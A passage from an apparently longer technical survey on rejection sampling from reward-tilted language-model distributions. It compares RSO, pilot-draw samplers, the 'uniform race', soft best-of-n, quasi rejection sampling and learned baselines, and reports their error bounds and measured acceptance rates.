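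No algorithm avoids this problem if the reward could be anything. A sampler that returns one of the responses it has drawn and is exact for every reward function needs at least 1/p proposals on average, where p is the base probability of any given response y. The proof compares two runs with the same draws and random numbers, one with the actual reward and one with a reward that differs only at y. If the altered reward of y is high enough, the second run must return y with probability close to 1, so it must also draw y with probability close to 1. The two runs are identical until they draw y, so the same is true of the first run. But the probability that the first run draws y is at most p times its average number of proposals, so that average must be at least 1/p. This holds even if the actual reward is constant and the first draw would have been fine. For the 1,000-token response in the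 earlier example, 1/p is about 10^434.

A developer therefore needs either a reward with a known upper limit or a sampler that is only approximately exact.

### Bounds that are too high or too low

Some rewards have a limit by construction. A pass/fail test never gives more than 1, and neither does a classifier that outputs a probability. Such a limit B is valid for every prompt, but the best response to a particular prompt may score well below it. Using B in place of r_max multiplies every acceptance probability by exp(−(B − r_max)/β), so the average number of proposals rises from M to

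M × exp((B − r_max)/β).

The increase depends only on the gap and the temperature. For a reward between 0 and 1 whose best response scores 0.7:

| Temperature β | Increase in the number of proposals |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 times |
| 0.2 | 4.5 times |
| 0.1 | 20 times |
| 0.05 | 403 times |
| 0.02 | 3.3 million times |

With the uniform rewards above and β = 0.05, the average number of proposals rises from 14 to about 5,650. The output is exact in both cases. If a developer uses the same B for every prompt, the increase is largest for prompts to which the base model has no good response.

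If the bound is too low, the sampler needs fewer proposals but samples from the wrong distribution. With a bound of 0.6 in the same example, the sampler treats every reward above 0.6 as 0.6. It needs 4.7 proposals on average instead of 14, but the share of outputs with rewards above 0.6 falls from 86% to 67%. A response with a reward of 0.7 is underrepresented by a factor of exp(2) ≈ 7.4 relative to responses at or below the bound.

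The developer may not notice that the bound is too low, because the error is detectable only if a proposal's reward exceeds the bound. Raising the bound then does not correct earlier runs that ended before such a proposal appeared.

### RSO and the maximum of a finite pool

Liu and colleagues faced this problem in 2023 with RSO (statistical rejection sampling optimization), their method for collecting training pairs from the tilted distribution. Their reward was the log odds that a reward model prefers a response to a baseline response. Log odds have no upper limit, so there was no safe B to use. RSO instead takes the maximum over a finite pool of candidates:

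1. Draw 64 responses from the base model and score them.
2. Set r_max to the highest reward among the candidates still in the pool.
3. Go through the pool and accept each candidate with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), stopping once there are eight accepted responses.
4. If there are fewer than eight, remove the accepted ones from the pool and return to step 2.

Each pass accepts at least one candidate, because the highest-scoring remaining candidate has acceptance probability 1. At a temperature of zero, the procedure picks the eight highest-scoring responses.

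According to Liu and colleagues' theorem, as the number of candidates goes to infinity, the procedure generates distinct samples from the tilted distribution at the acceptance rate of von Neumann's procedure. The theorem does not quantify the error for 64 candidates or any other finite number.

The eight responses are not independent draws from the target, even with an unlimited pool, because the procedure never selects the same response twice. In the three-response example, a request for three responses always returns A, B and C, whatever their rewards. The published code also keeps only one copy of each distinct response in the pool, which discards how common it was. With a large pool and a request for a single response, the code would return C about 58% of the time, although C's target probability is 6.1%. This hardly matters for long texts, which a model seldom repeats word for word.

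The approximation was still useful for training. In Liu and colleagues' test on summaries of Reddit posts, human raters chose the RSO-trained model's summary 48% of the time, compared with 21% for a model trained on existing human-labelled pairs and 10% for one trained on pairs of ordinary base-model responses. Liu and colleagues tried four temperatures (0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5), and 0.5 gave the best results according to their reward model.

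### Estimating the normaliser from pilot draws

Foster and colleagues introduced a sampler that does come with a guarantee for a finite number of proposals, and Rohatgi and colleagues restate it in a slightly more general form. The developer supplies an acceptance bound T on the density ratio w and a permitted failure probability δ. The sampler works in two stages, each with n = 4T log(4/δ) proposals:

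1. Draw n pilot responses and average exp(r/β) over them. Call this estimate of the normaliser Ẑ.
2. Draw up to n new responses and accept each with probability min(exp(r/β)/(ẐT), 1). Output the first accepted response.
3. If the second stage accepts nothing, output one more base-model response without testing it.

The total is at most 8T log(4/δ) + 1 proposals. If T is at least 4M, the total variation error is at most δ.

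The factor of 4 allows for error in Ẑ. Each pilot value of w lies between 0 and M and has mean 1, so with this many pilot draws, Ẑ is within 50% of Z with probability at least 1 − δ/2. The sampler bounds w by TẐ/Z. If Ẑ is within 50% of Z, this bound is at least 2M, so the sampler clips nothing and every accepted response has exactly the target distribution. The bound is also at most 1.5T, so the probability of n rejections in a row is at most (δ/4)^(8/3), which is much smaller than δ.

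For the uniform rewards with β = 0.05, the smallest permitted T is 56. Keeping the error to at most 0.01 then requires up to about 2,700 proposals. The sampler always makes half of these as pilot draws, but the second stage usually stops after about 56 proposals.

The method replaces the unknown r_max with another unknown, M, which depends on both r_max and Z. It can still be more convenient, because a developer can set T according to how many proposals they can draw and use the same T for every prompt, even if reward levels differ greatly between prompts. The guarantee then covers every prompt with M ≤ T/4, but the developer cannot tell from the pilot draws which prompts those are. In the version with the one-in-a-million response, T would have to be over 22,000, and a pilot run of a thousand draws would almost always look the same as before.

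Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, raise the same objection to VGB, a sampler by Rohatgi and colleagues that builds a response step by step and sometimes backtracks. VGB uses this rejection step for large vocabularies, so it requires a bound on the single-step density ratio in advance. Zhu and Lu's alternative runs in time of the same order without that bound. It corrects its samples with the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which only compares the weights of two responses.

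### The uniform race

In September 2026, Shin and colleagues published an algorithm for a fixed number of proposals, N, that requires neither r_max nor Z nor an acceptance bound:

1. Draw N responses y_1, …, y_N from the base model and compute their rewards.
2. For each response, draw an independent number u_i uniformly between 0 and 1.
3. Return the response with the highest score, exp(r(y_i)/β)/u_i.

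Taking the logarithm of the score and multiplying by β gives r(y_i) − β log u_i. The algorithm therefore adds an independent, exponentially distributed bonus with mean β to each reward and returns the response with the highest total.

Dividing every score by Z does not change which is highest, so for the analysis one can replace exp(r/β) with w. Rejection sampling with acceptance bound T accepts a response if u ≤ w/T, or equivalently if w/u ≥ T. The score w/u is thus the largest acceptance bound at which the response would be accepted, and the race returns the response for which this bound is largest.

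Shin and colleagues point out that the rule is a special case of priority sampling, an older method from 2007 for estimating totals over parts of a weighted list. They contribute the analysis of the distribution of the returned response.

#### Why the error is at most (1 − 1/M)^N

For a response with density ratio w(y), the score w(y)/u always exceeds w(y), and it has probability density w(y)/s² at each higher value s. The probability density that one proposal is y with score s is therefore

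π_ref(y) × w(y)/s² = π_β(y)/s² if s > w(y), and zero otherwise.

If a score s is above M, then s > w(y) for every response y. The density is then the target probability of y times a factor that does not depend on y, so a proposal with such a score follows the target distribution exactly. The proposal wins if the other N − 1 scores are lower, and the probability of this depends on s but not on y. So whenever the winning score exceeds M, the returned response is an exact sample.

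One proposal's score exceeds M with probability 1/M, which is also the acceptance rate of von Neumann's procedure. The probability that none of the N scores exceeds M is (1 − 1/M)^N, so the total variation error is at most this value.

For the uniform rewards with β = 0.05, 63 proposals bring this limit below 0.01. Rejection sampling that stops after at most 63 proposals has the same guarantee, but only if the developer knows that r_max is 0.7. The pilot method needs up to about 2,700 proposals for its guarantee.

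Shin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm has a better guarantee of this kind. For any C, every algorithm that returns one of N proposals has an error arbitrarily close to (1 − 1/C)^N, or larger, for some pairs of base model and target with a maximum density ratio of at most C. The hard cases are again targets concentrated on one rare response, because knowing M does not help if every proposal misses that response.

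#### The best acceptance bound, without choosing it

If M is huge or infinite, (1 − 1/M)^N is useless. Shin and colleagues' main theorem covers these cases by comparing the race with clipped rejection sampling at every acceptance bound T. With ℰ(T) again standing for the E-divergence, the error of the race is at most

ℰ(T) + (1 − (1 − ℰ(T))/T)^N

for every T. The first term limits the error from clipping, and the second is the probability that clipped rejection sampling rejects all N proposals.

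This can be proved by running both algorithms on the same proposals and uniform numbers. Rejection sampling accepts at least one proposal exactly when the highest score is at least T. It then returns the first response whose score reaches T, while the race returns the one with the highest score. Clipping makes high-ratio responses too rare, and picking the highest score makes them more common, but no more common than in the target distribution. The race's error in this case is therefore no larger than the error from clipping. If every score is below T, the error is at most 1, which accounts for the second term.

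T appears only in the proof, so the race has the guarantee of the best T automatically. For a standard normal reward at tilt strength λ = 2, where M is infinite, the earlier calculation with T = 775 and 3,600 proposals gave an error of at most 0.014. The best choice for 3,600 proposals is closer to T = 550, which reduces the limit to about 0.008. The race achieves this without anyone working out the 550. (The theorem concerns the guarantee for clipped rejection sampling at the best T. The actual error at that T can be smaller.)

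In the example with the one-in-a-million response, M is about 5,600, so (1 − 1/M)^N is close to 1 for N = 63 proposals. But the theorem with T near 14 limits the error to 0.015. The race will almost never return the rare response, but its error is small because the response is also rare under the target distribution.

The developer must still choose N for the race, and the error at that N depends on quantities the developer does not know. If a valid limit B is available, a winning score of at least exp(B/β) shows that the returned response is an exact draw. Without such a limit, the developer cannot tell from the output how accurate the race is.

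#### Equivalent procedures

Suppose each of the N candidates is kept with probability exp((r − r_top)/β), where r_top is the highest reward among them, and one of those kept is then chosen uniformly. Shin and colleagues prove that this rule selects each candidate with the same probability as the race. RSO is very close to this rule, because it considers the candidates in random order, which makes the first one it accepts a uniform choice among all those that would pass. If the code kept repeated responses as separate candidates, its first selection would therefore have the race's distribution and guarantees. For 64 candidates, the error is at most 0.001 if M is 10 and 0.53 if M is 100. The guarantees do not extend to the other seven responses.

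The other equivalent procedure is independent Metropolis–Hastings. It starts with one base-model response, then draws N − 1 more. Each new response replaces the current one with probability min(1, exp((r_new − r_current)/β)), and the output is the response that is current at the end. For every N, this output has the same distribution as the race's output, although the two procedures can pick different responses from the same candidates. The distributions may differ if the developer decides when to stop based on the results.

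Other selection rules can do better for particular targets, but not for every target. Shin and colleagues consider rules that depend only on the relative weights of the candidates and treat all candidates alike. If the error of such a rule stays within a constant factor of (1 − 1/M)^N for every base model and target, the rule must select each candidate with the same probability as the race does.

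#### Comparison with soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n chooses among its candidates in proportion to exp(r/β), a method statisticians call sampling importance resampling. Shin and colleagues prove that, with the same N, the race's total variation error and its KL divergence in either direction are never larger than those of soft best-of-n. In the three-response example, the race has an error of 0.067 with three proposals and 0.010 with ten, while soft best-of-n has errors of 0.092 and 0.037.

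A case with two outcomes shows where the difference comes from. The base model gives each outcome probability 1/2, and the target gives them 1/4 and 3/4, so the density ratios are 0.5 and 1.5. With two proposals, the algorithms can differ only if both outcomes appear, which happens half the time. Soft best-of-2 then picks the second outcome with probability 3/4, which is its target probability. But a quarter of the time both proposals are the first outcome, and a quarter of the time both are the second. Overall, soft best-of-2 returns the second outcome with probability

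1/4 + 1/2 × 3/4 = 0.625,

for an error of 0.125. When both outcomes appear, the race picks the second with probability 5/6, which partly makes up for the cases without a choice. Its overall probability is 0.667 and its error is 0.083.

The race's error falls much faster as N grows. It is exactly (3/4) × 3^(−N), while that of soft best-of-n is close to 3/(16N) for large N. Soft best-of-n divides each candidate's weight by the total weight of the candidates, which is larger when the set happens to contain many high-weight candidates. Each of those then gets a smaller share, so the second outcome remains too rare even when almost every set contains both outcomes.

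Shin and colleagues also analyse the pilot method, adapted to use N proposals in total. The last column of the table gives a lower bound on the method's error that holds for every δ chosen in advance.

| Proposals N | Uniform race | Soft best-of-n | Pilot method, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.079 | 0.042 |
| 11 | 0.000004 | 0.018 | 0.0026 |
| 21 | 7 × 10^−11 | 0.0093 | 0.00008 |

For every base model and target, the race's error is at most that of the pilot method with the same N. In this example, the practical difference is smaller than it appears in the table. If δ is set to suit the desired error, both methods need a number of proposals proportional to the logarithm of 1/error, so the pilot method is slower only by a constant factor. Soft best-of-n needs twice as many proposals each time the error halves.

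### Tests on mathematics problems

Shin and colleagues tested the race on problems from GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH500 (competition mathematics). For each problem, they generated 4,096 responses with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and scored them with OASST, an open reward model. They treated this fixed pool as the base model and drew candidates from it at random with replacement. Because the pool is finite, they could compute the tilted distribution exactly and compare each algorithm's outputs with it.

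They compared the race with soft best-of-n, the pilot method, and rejection sampling with the pool's true maximum reward. They tried seven values of δ for the pilot method and reported the best result for each setting, an advantage that a developer would not have.

The most detailed test used one GSM8K problem at β = 0.15 and β = 0.85, with one million trials. At both temperatures, the race had lower measured total variation error than soft best-of-n and the pilot method, and performed about as well as rejection sampling with the true maximum.

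The differences in error did not always affect how often the answers were correct. At β = 0.15 and larger N, the race, soft best-of-n and the pilot method were all close to the exact target's accuracy, although their total variation errors visibly differed. At β = 0.85, accuracy followed total variation error more closely, and the race reached the target's accuracy with fewer proposals. If the reward model prefers wrong answers, the tilted distribution is less accurate than the base model, so a sampler that matches it more closely can give fewer correct answers.

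Shin and colleagues found the same pattern on other GSM8K problems, on MATH500 and at temperatures from 0.01 to 2, with 100,000 trials per setting. The problems varied greatly in difficulty. On some, the algorithms soon became indistinguishable as N increased, while on others they remained far apart over the whole range of N.

These measurements cannot confirm very small errors, because even an exact sampler's observed frequencies differ from the true probabilities by chance. If the target were spread evenly over 4,096 distinct responses, chance alone would produce a measured error of about 0.026 with a million trials and 0.08 with 100,000. The evidence that errors are exponentially small in the two-outcome case is therefore the proof, not these measurements.

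The fixed pool also removes the main difficulty of real generation. Every response in it has a probability of at least 1/4,096, so at any temperature M is at most 4,096 and about 19,000 proposals guarantee an error below 0.01. The largest reward is known because someone has scored every response. When a model generates new text, M has no such bound and the largest reward is unknown. A response with probability one in a million and an extreme reward would be missing from the pool 99.6% of the time, and the test would then not measure its effect on M.

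## Acceptance rates measured on language models

The tests of the uniform race drew from a fixed pool whose largest reward was known. Other researchers have measured acceptance rates on newly generated text. Most used yes/no constraints, such as requiring a certain word. The acceptance rate is then the share of base-model responses that pass, which equals exp(−KL).

### Quasi rejection sampling

Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, introduced quasi rejection sampling. This is clipped rejection sampling with proposals from any model whose output probabilities one can compute. Its main novelty is a way to measure the trade-off between speed and accuracy. From one large sample of proposals, weighted by their density ratios, they estimate both the acceptance rate and the total variation distance from the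 target for any acceptance bound. (They write β for the acceptance bound.)

Their first test used the Poisson pair from the earlier calculation, with a target of rate 11 and proposals of rate 10. M is infinite, and without any rejection the proposal distribution is at a distance of 0.123 from the target. In five runs of ten million proposals each, the estimated distance fell below 0.0001 at an acceptance rate of 0.25, or four proposals per output. Direct calculation confirmed the estimate, giving a distance of about 0.00001 at that rate.

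The next target was text from GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, that mentions "Wikileaks". About one in 10,000 GPT-2 texts does, so filtering its output is exact but takes about 10,000 proposals per accepted text. Clipping barely helps, because all acceptable texts have the same density ratio. With an average of 1,000 proposals, the distance from the target would still be 0.9.

Eikema and colleagues therefore changed the proposals. They tried GPT-2 with five prompts, such as "Here is what I know about Wikileaks:", and a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned to approximate the target. They plotted the estimated distance against acceptance rates down to 0.00001, using a million samples from each proposal. Some prompts worked much better than others. The fine-tuned model worked best, reaching very small distances at higher acceptance rates than filtering GPT-2's own text allows.

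Another task corrected a gender imbalance. The base model was GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies, and the target contained only scientists, half of them women. Among all distributions that meet these two conditions, the target has the smallest KL divergence from the base model. Its density ratio depends only on the kind of biography, so the published frequencies determine M:

| Kind of biography | Base model | Target | Density ratio |
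|---|---|---|---|
| Female scientist | 0.14% | 50% | 357 |
| Other scientist | 1.66% | 50% | 30 |
| Not a scientist | 98.2% | 0% | 0 |

An exact sampler would keep every female scientist and 8.4% of the other scientists, for an average of 357 proposals. exp(KL) is 104.

Eikema and colleagues used a fine-tuned model for the proposals instead. At an acceptance rate of 0.1, the estimated distance from the target was 0.27, and 44.8% of the biographies were about women. A clipped sampler with base-model proposals would need an average of 164 proposals per accepted biography to get that close to the target, compared with 10 for the fine-tuned model. At an acceptance rate of 0.001, the share of women was 49.5% and the match was nearly perfect, but this takes an average of 1,000 proposals, almost three times as many as exact sampling from the base model. The fine-tuned model writes about scientists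 far more often, but it also makes some acceptable biographies much rarer than they should be, and the sampler has to compensate.

In the third task, the target was GPT-2's distribution restricted to paraphrases of a given sentence, as measured by a similarity score. The proposals came from translating the sentence into German and back. At an acceptance rate of 0.00001, or about ten accepted paraphrases per million proposals, the estimated distances for three sentences were 0.20, 0.42 and nearly zero.

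Eikema and colleagues also describe a version that adjusts the acceptance bound automatically. It raises the bound to the largest density ratio seen so far, unless this would push the acceptance rate below a chosen minimum. For each proposal, it stores the density ratio divided by the proposal's uniform random number, which is the score the uniform race uses. When the bound rises, it drops stored responses whose scores fall below the new bound.

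### Training the proposal model

Kim and colleagues measured the base model's pass rate on two tasks, then tested how much a trained proposal model improves it. In the first task, Gemma-2B writes 30 tokens that must include the string "amazing". In the second, a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on short stories continues a story with a sad opening, and a classifier must rate the last sentence as highly positive.

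About a million base-model samples per task gave estimated pass rates of 0.0023 and 0.005, which correspond to 435 and 200 proposals per accepted response. The samples included about 2,300 and 5,000 passing texts, so the random error in each rate is at most about 2% of its value.

GUARD trains a second model to imitate the passing responses and then filters that model's output. Training starts with responses to a prompt that asks for the required property, which avoids a long initial phase with almost no passing examples. It then continues on the model's own samples, weighting each passing response by its target probability divided by its probability under the current model. The acceptance rates rose to 0.416 and 0.306, or about 2.4 and 3.3 proposals per output.

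In the first task, the KL divergence of the target from GUARD's filtered outputs was 0.633. Pinsker's inequality then bounds the total variation distance only at about 0.56, but the outputs seem fairly similar to the target by other measures. The average similarity between pairs of texts was 0.365 for the target, 0.372 for GUARD and 0.488 when the model was prompted instead of trained. Prompting also made "amazing" appear too early in the text, while GUARD spread it out much as the target does.

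Kim and colleagues also tried a sampler that never rejects. If "amazing" has not appeared in the first 29 tokens, the sampler adds it as the last one. The KL divergence of the target from this sampler was 6.06, almost the same as the 6.07 (log 435) from the unfiltered base model. The two are close because most of the target consists of texts that contain the word within the first 29 tokens. The sampler gives those texts the same probability as the base model does, so their density ratio is still 435.

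Quasi rejection sampling can reduce the remaining error of a trained proposal model. In a test with a weaker proposal model, halving the divergence took 1.36 times as many proposals as plain filtering, and reducing it to a tenth took almost 10 times as many. With independent Metropolis–Hastings, the same reductions took 10 and 50 times as many. These comparisons were based only on the position of "amazing" in the text, so they could miss other differences.

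Training for the first task used 800,000 samples, enough to produce about 1,840 exact outputs from the base model. GUARD therefore saves samples only if a developer needs more than about 1,850 outputs with the same constraint, and this comparison leaves out the computation for weight updates.

### Outputs with a strict format

Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, report how many samples it takes to get outputs that follow a formal grammar. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, two model families from 2024. The table gives the average number of samples per valid output with plain rejection sampling:

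| Output | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain extender (a class of molecules) | 1.05 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| Isocyanate molecule | 1.39 | 1.15 | 1.17 |
| Database query in SQL | 2.06 | 1.98 | 1.86 |
| Acrylate molecule | 21 | 30 | 30 |
| JSON, XML or SQL test file | over 20 | over 20 | over 20 |

The same model's outputs can pass nearly always on one task and less than 5% of the time on another. For the test files, no model produced 100 valid outputs in 2,000 attempts, even with the grammar in the prompt. A larger model, Llama 70B, needed 4.3 samples per acrylate.

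The molecule counts somewhat overstate how much sampling rejection requires, because Parys and colleagues counted only new, distinct molecules. The Qwen models generated acrylates that were very similar to one another, so repeats may explain part of these models' high numbers. The acrylate figures in the table are extrapolations from runs that ended before reaching 100 molecules.

The hardest case was an earlier version of the SQL test files. Its rule, in line with *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), required every file to contain a line that sets a time limit. The prompt had no example of such a line, and none of the 2,000 samples passed.

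Parys and colleagues propose an exact sampler that checks, for each text it generates, which next tokens would have broken the grammar at each position. It removes the probability of these tokens from later draws, which leaves the relative probabilities of all valid texts unchanged. For Llama 8B, this reduced the number of samples needed to generate 100 acrylates from about 2,100 to 277. The theorem that exact samplers need at least M proposals does not apply because the proposal distribution changes between draws.

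This sampler requires a constraint that can fail partway through a text, so a reward model that scores only complete responses would not identify any dead ends. Even without a time limit, the sampler accepted fewer than one sample in a thousand.

### Learned bounds for step-by-step sampling

Madhow and colleagues study rewards with more than two levels and a sampler that accepts or rejects each step of generation. They test it on diffusion models, which start from noise or masked tokens and produce the output gradually. The sampler accepts a proposed next state with probability exp(v − B), where v, the value of the state, is the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over its possible completions, and B is an upper bound on r/β. In practice, a second neural network estimates v.

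As with complete responses, a bound that is safe in every case makes low temperatures infeasible. If all possible next states have the same value, 5 below B, the sampler still needs 148 proposals on average, even though it does not matter which state it picks.

Learned Chernoff baselines replace B with a prediction that depends on the current state. A network roughly predicts the next state's value, and the method adds a margin so that proposals rarely exceed the baseline. It sets the margin with the Chernoff bound, which uses an average of exponentials to limit the probability of large values. In the example, a baseline just above the common value would let the sampler accept nearly every proposal. The sampler clips values above the baseline, so its output is approximate.

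#### Compared with rejection sampling

The largest saving over rejection sampling came from a test on two-dimensional points rather than language. Only about one in 900 points from the base model earned the reward. Step-by-step rejection sampling with the safe bound took 69 times as much generation as drawing one point from the base model. Learned baselines reduced this to 5.5 times, a 12.5-fold saving, and the two methods' points looked much the same. Both sets differed from the true target because of errors in the estimated values.

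Von Neumann's rejection sampling, applied to complete points, would be exact without any estimated values. At the temperature of 0.2 that Madhow and colleagues used, it would take an average of 127 proposals to accept one point.

#### Compared with best-of-N

The language test prompted LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model from 2025, for a three-sentence story whose sentences begin with A, B and C. The reward was one third for each correct letter. The last column gives the amount of generation relative to one ordinary response.

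| Method | Average reward | All letters correct | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.766 | 52.0% | 1.00 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.893 | 74.6% | 2.00 |
| Learned baselines, β = 0.3 | 0.885 | 74.2% | 1.21 |
| Learned baselines, β = 0.1 | 0.917 | 81.8% | 1.59 |
| Step-by-step rejection, β = 0.3 | 0.863 | 70.6% | 1.98 |
| Step-by-step rejection, β = 0.1 | 0.923 | 83.2% | 12.60 |

Learned baselines used 40% less generation than best-of-2 at β = 0.3 and 20% less at β = 0.1. Their average reward was slightly lower at β = 0.3 and slightly higher at β = 0.1, but both differences are within the margin of error.

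Rejection sampling on complete stories would work well here. LLaDA gets all three letters right in 52% of its stories, and the sampler always accepts those, so it needs at most 1.92 proposals on average per accepted story at any temperature. At β = 0.1, at least 97% of accepted stories would have all letters correct. The step-by-step methods reach only 82% to 83%, which suggests that their estimated values are far from accurate. Learned baselines help more when good responses are rare, as in the two-dimensional test.

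A third test used reward model scores on 102 prompts outside the training data. The average score was 2.52 without selection, 3.85 with learned baselines, which required 1.75 times as much generation, and 3.96 with best-of-2. The value network predicted average scores instead of the logarithm of an average exponential, so this sampler was not designed to sample from the tilted distribution.

### Tokens per accepted response

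The average number of tokens generated per accepted response is the average length of a proposal divided by the acceptance rate. The length has to be averaged over all proposals, since rejected ones cost just as much. In the "amazing" task every text has 30 tokens:

| Proposals | Acceptance rate | Proposals per output | Tokens per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.0023 | 435 | 13,000 |
| GUARD | 0.416 | 2.4 | 72 |

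A 99% chance of at least one accepted text from Gemma-2B takes about 2,000 proposals, or 60,000 tokens.

An acceptance rate for short texts does not apply to long ones. If a 1,000-token text behaved like 33 independent passages of 30 tokens, "amazing" would appear in about 7% of texts. Each output would then take about 14 proposals, or 14,000 tokens, which is nearly the same number of tokens as for the short texts. If every passage had to contain the word, the acceptance rate would be 0.0023^33, or about 10^−87.

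These figures don't include the compute used for scoring. A grammar checker can also save tokens by stopping generation at the first error, which isn't possible with a reward model that scores only complete responses.

### Responses that the sample missed

For a general reward, one might estimate M by drawing n base-model responses and dividing the largest exp(r/β) by the average. This estimate is at most n, because the largest of n positive numbers is at most their sum. A million draws therefore give an estimate of at most a million, even if M is a billion.

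In the Poisson test, ten million draws seldom include a count above 32. The density ratio at 32 is 7.8, so an estimate of M from those draws would usually be below 8, although M is infinite. The underestimate did little harm in this test because larger counts are also very rare under the target.

The same error can be serious if the missing responses are common under the target. In the earlier example of a rare response with a weight of 10^9, that response makes up half of the target's outputs, but a million draws from the base model would almost certainly miss it. The estimate of M would then be 1 when the true value is 5 × 10^8, and the estimated distance between the base model and the target would be zero when the true distance is 0.5.

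Eikema and colleagues' distance estimates have this weakness because they rely on samples from the proposal model. In the paraphrase task, the translation model chose each token from its 30 most likely options, so it could never produce some acceptable paraphrases. Drawing more samples would not show how much of the target those paraphrases make up.

Kim and colleagues could avoid much of this problem because filtering the base model gave them about 2,300 exact samples from the target. They used these to estimate the divergence of the target from GUARD's outputs. A kind of text that makes up 1% of the target would appear in that sample about 23 times, even if the trained model almost never wrote it. But this check is only possible when exact sampling takes a practical amount of compute.

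Estimates of M are more reliable for yes/no constraints with base-model proposals, because all passing responses have the same density ratio and only the pass rate is unknown. But a sample with no passes gives only a probable lower bound on M. The 2,000 failures in the SQL test make a pass rate above 0.15% unlikely, so M is probably at least 670. For the LLaDA stories, by contrast, the largest possible reward is known and about half of the responses reach it, so no unseen response could make M much larger.
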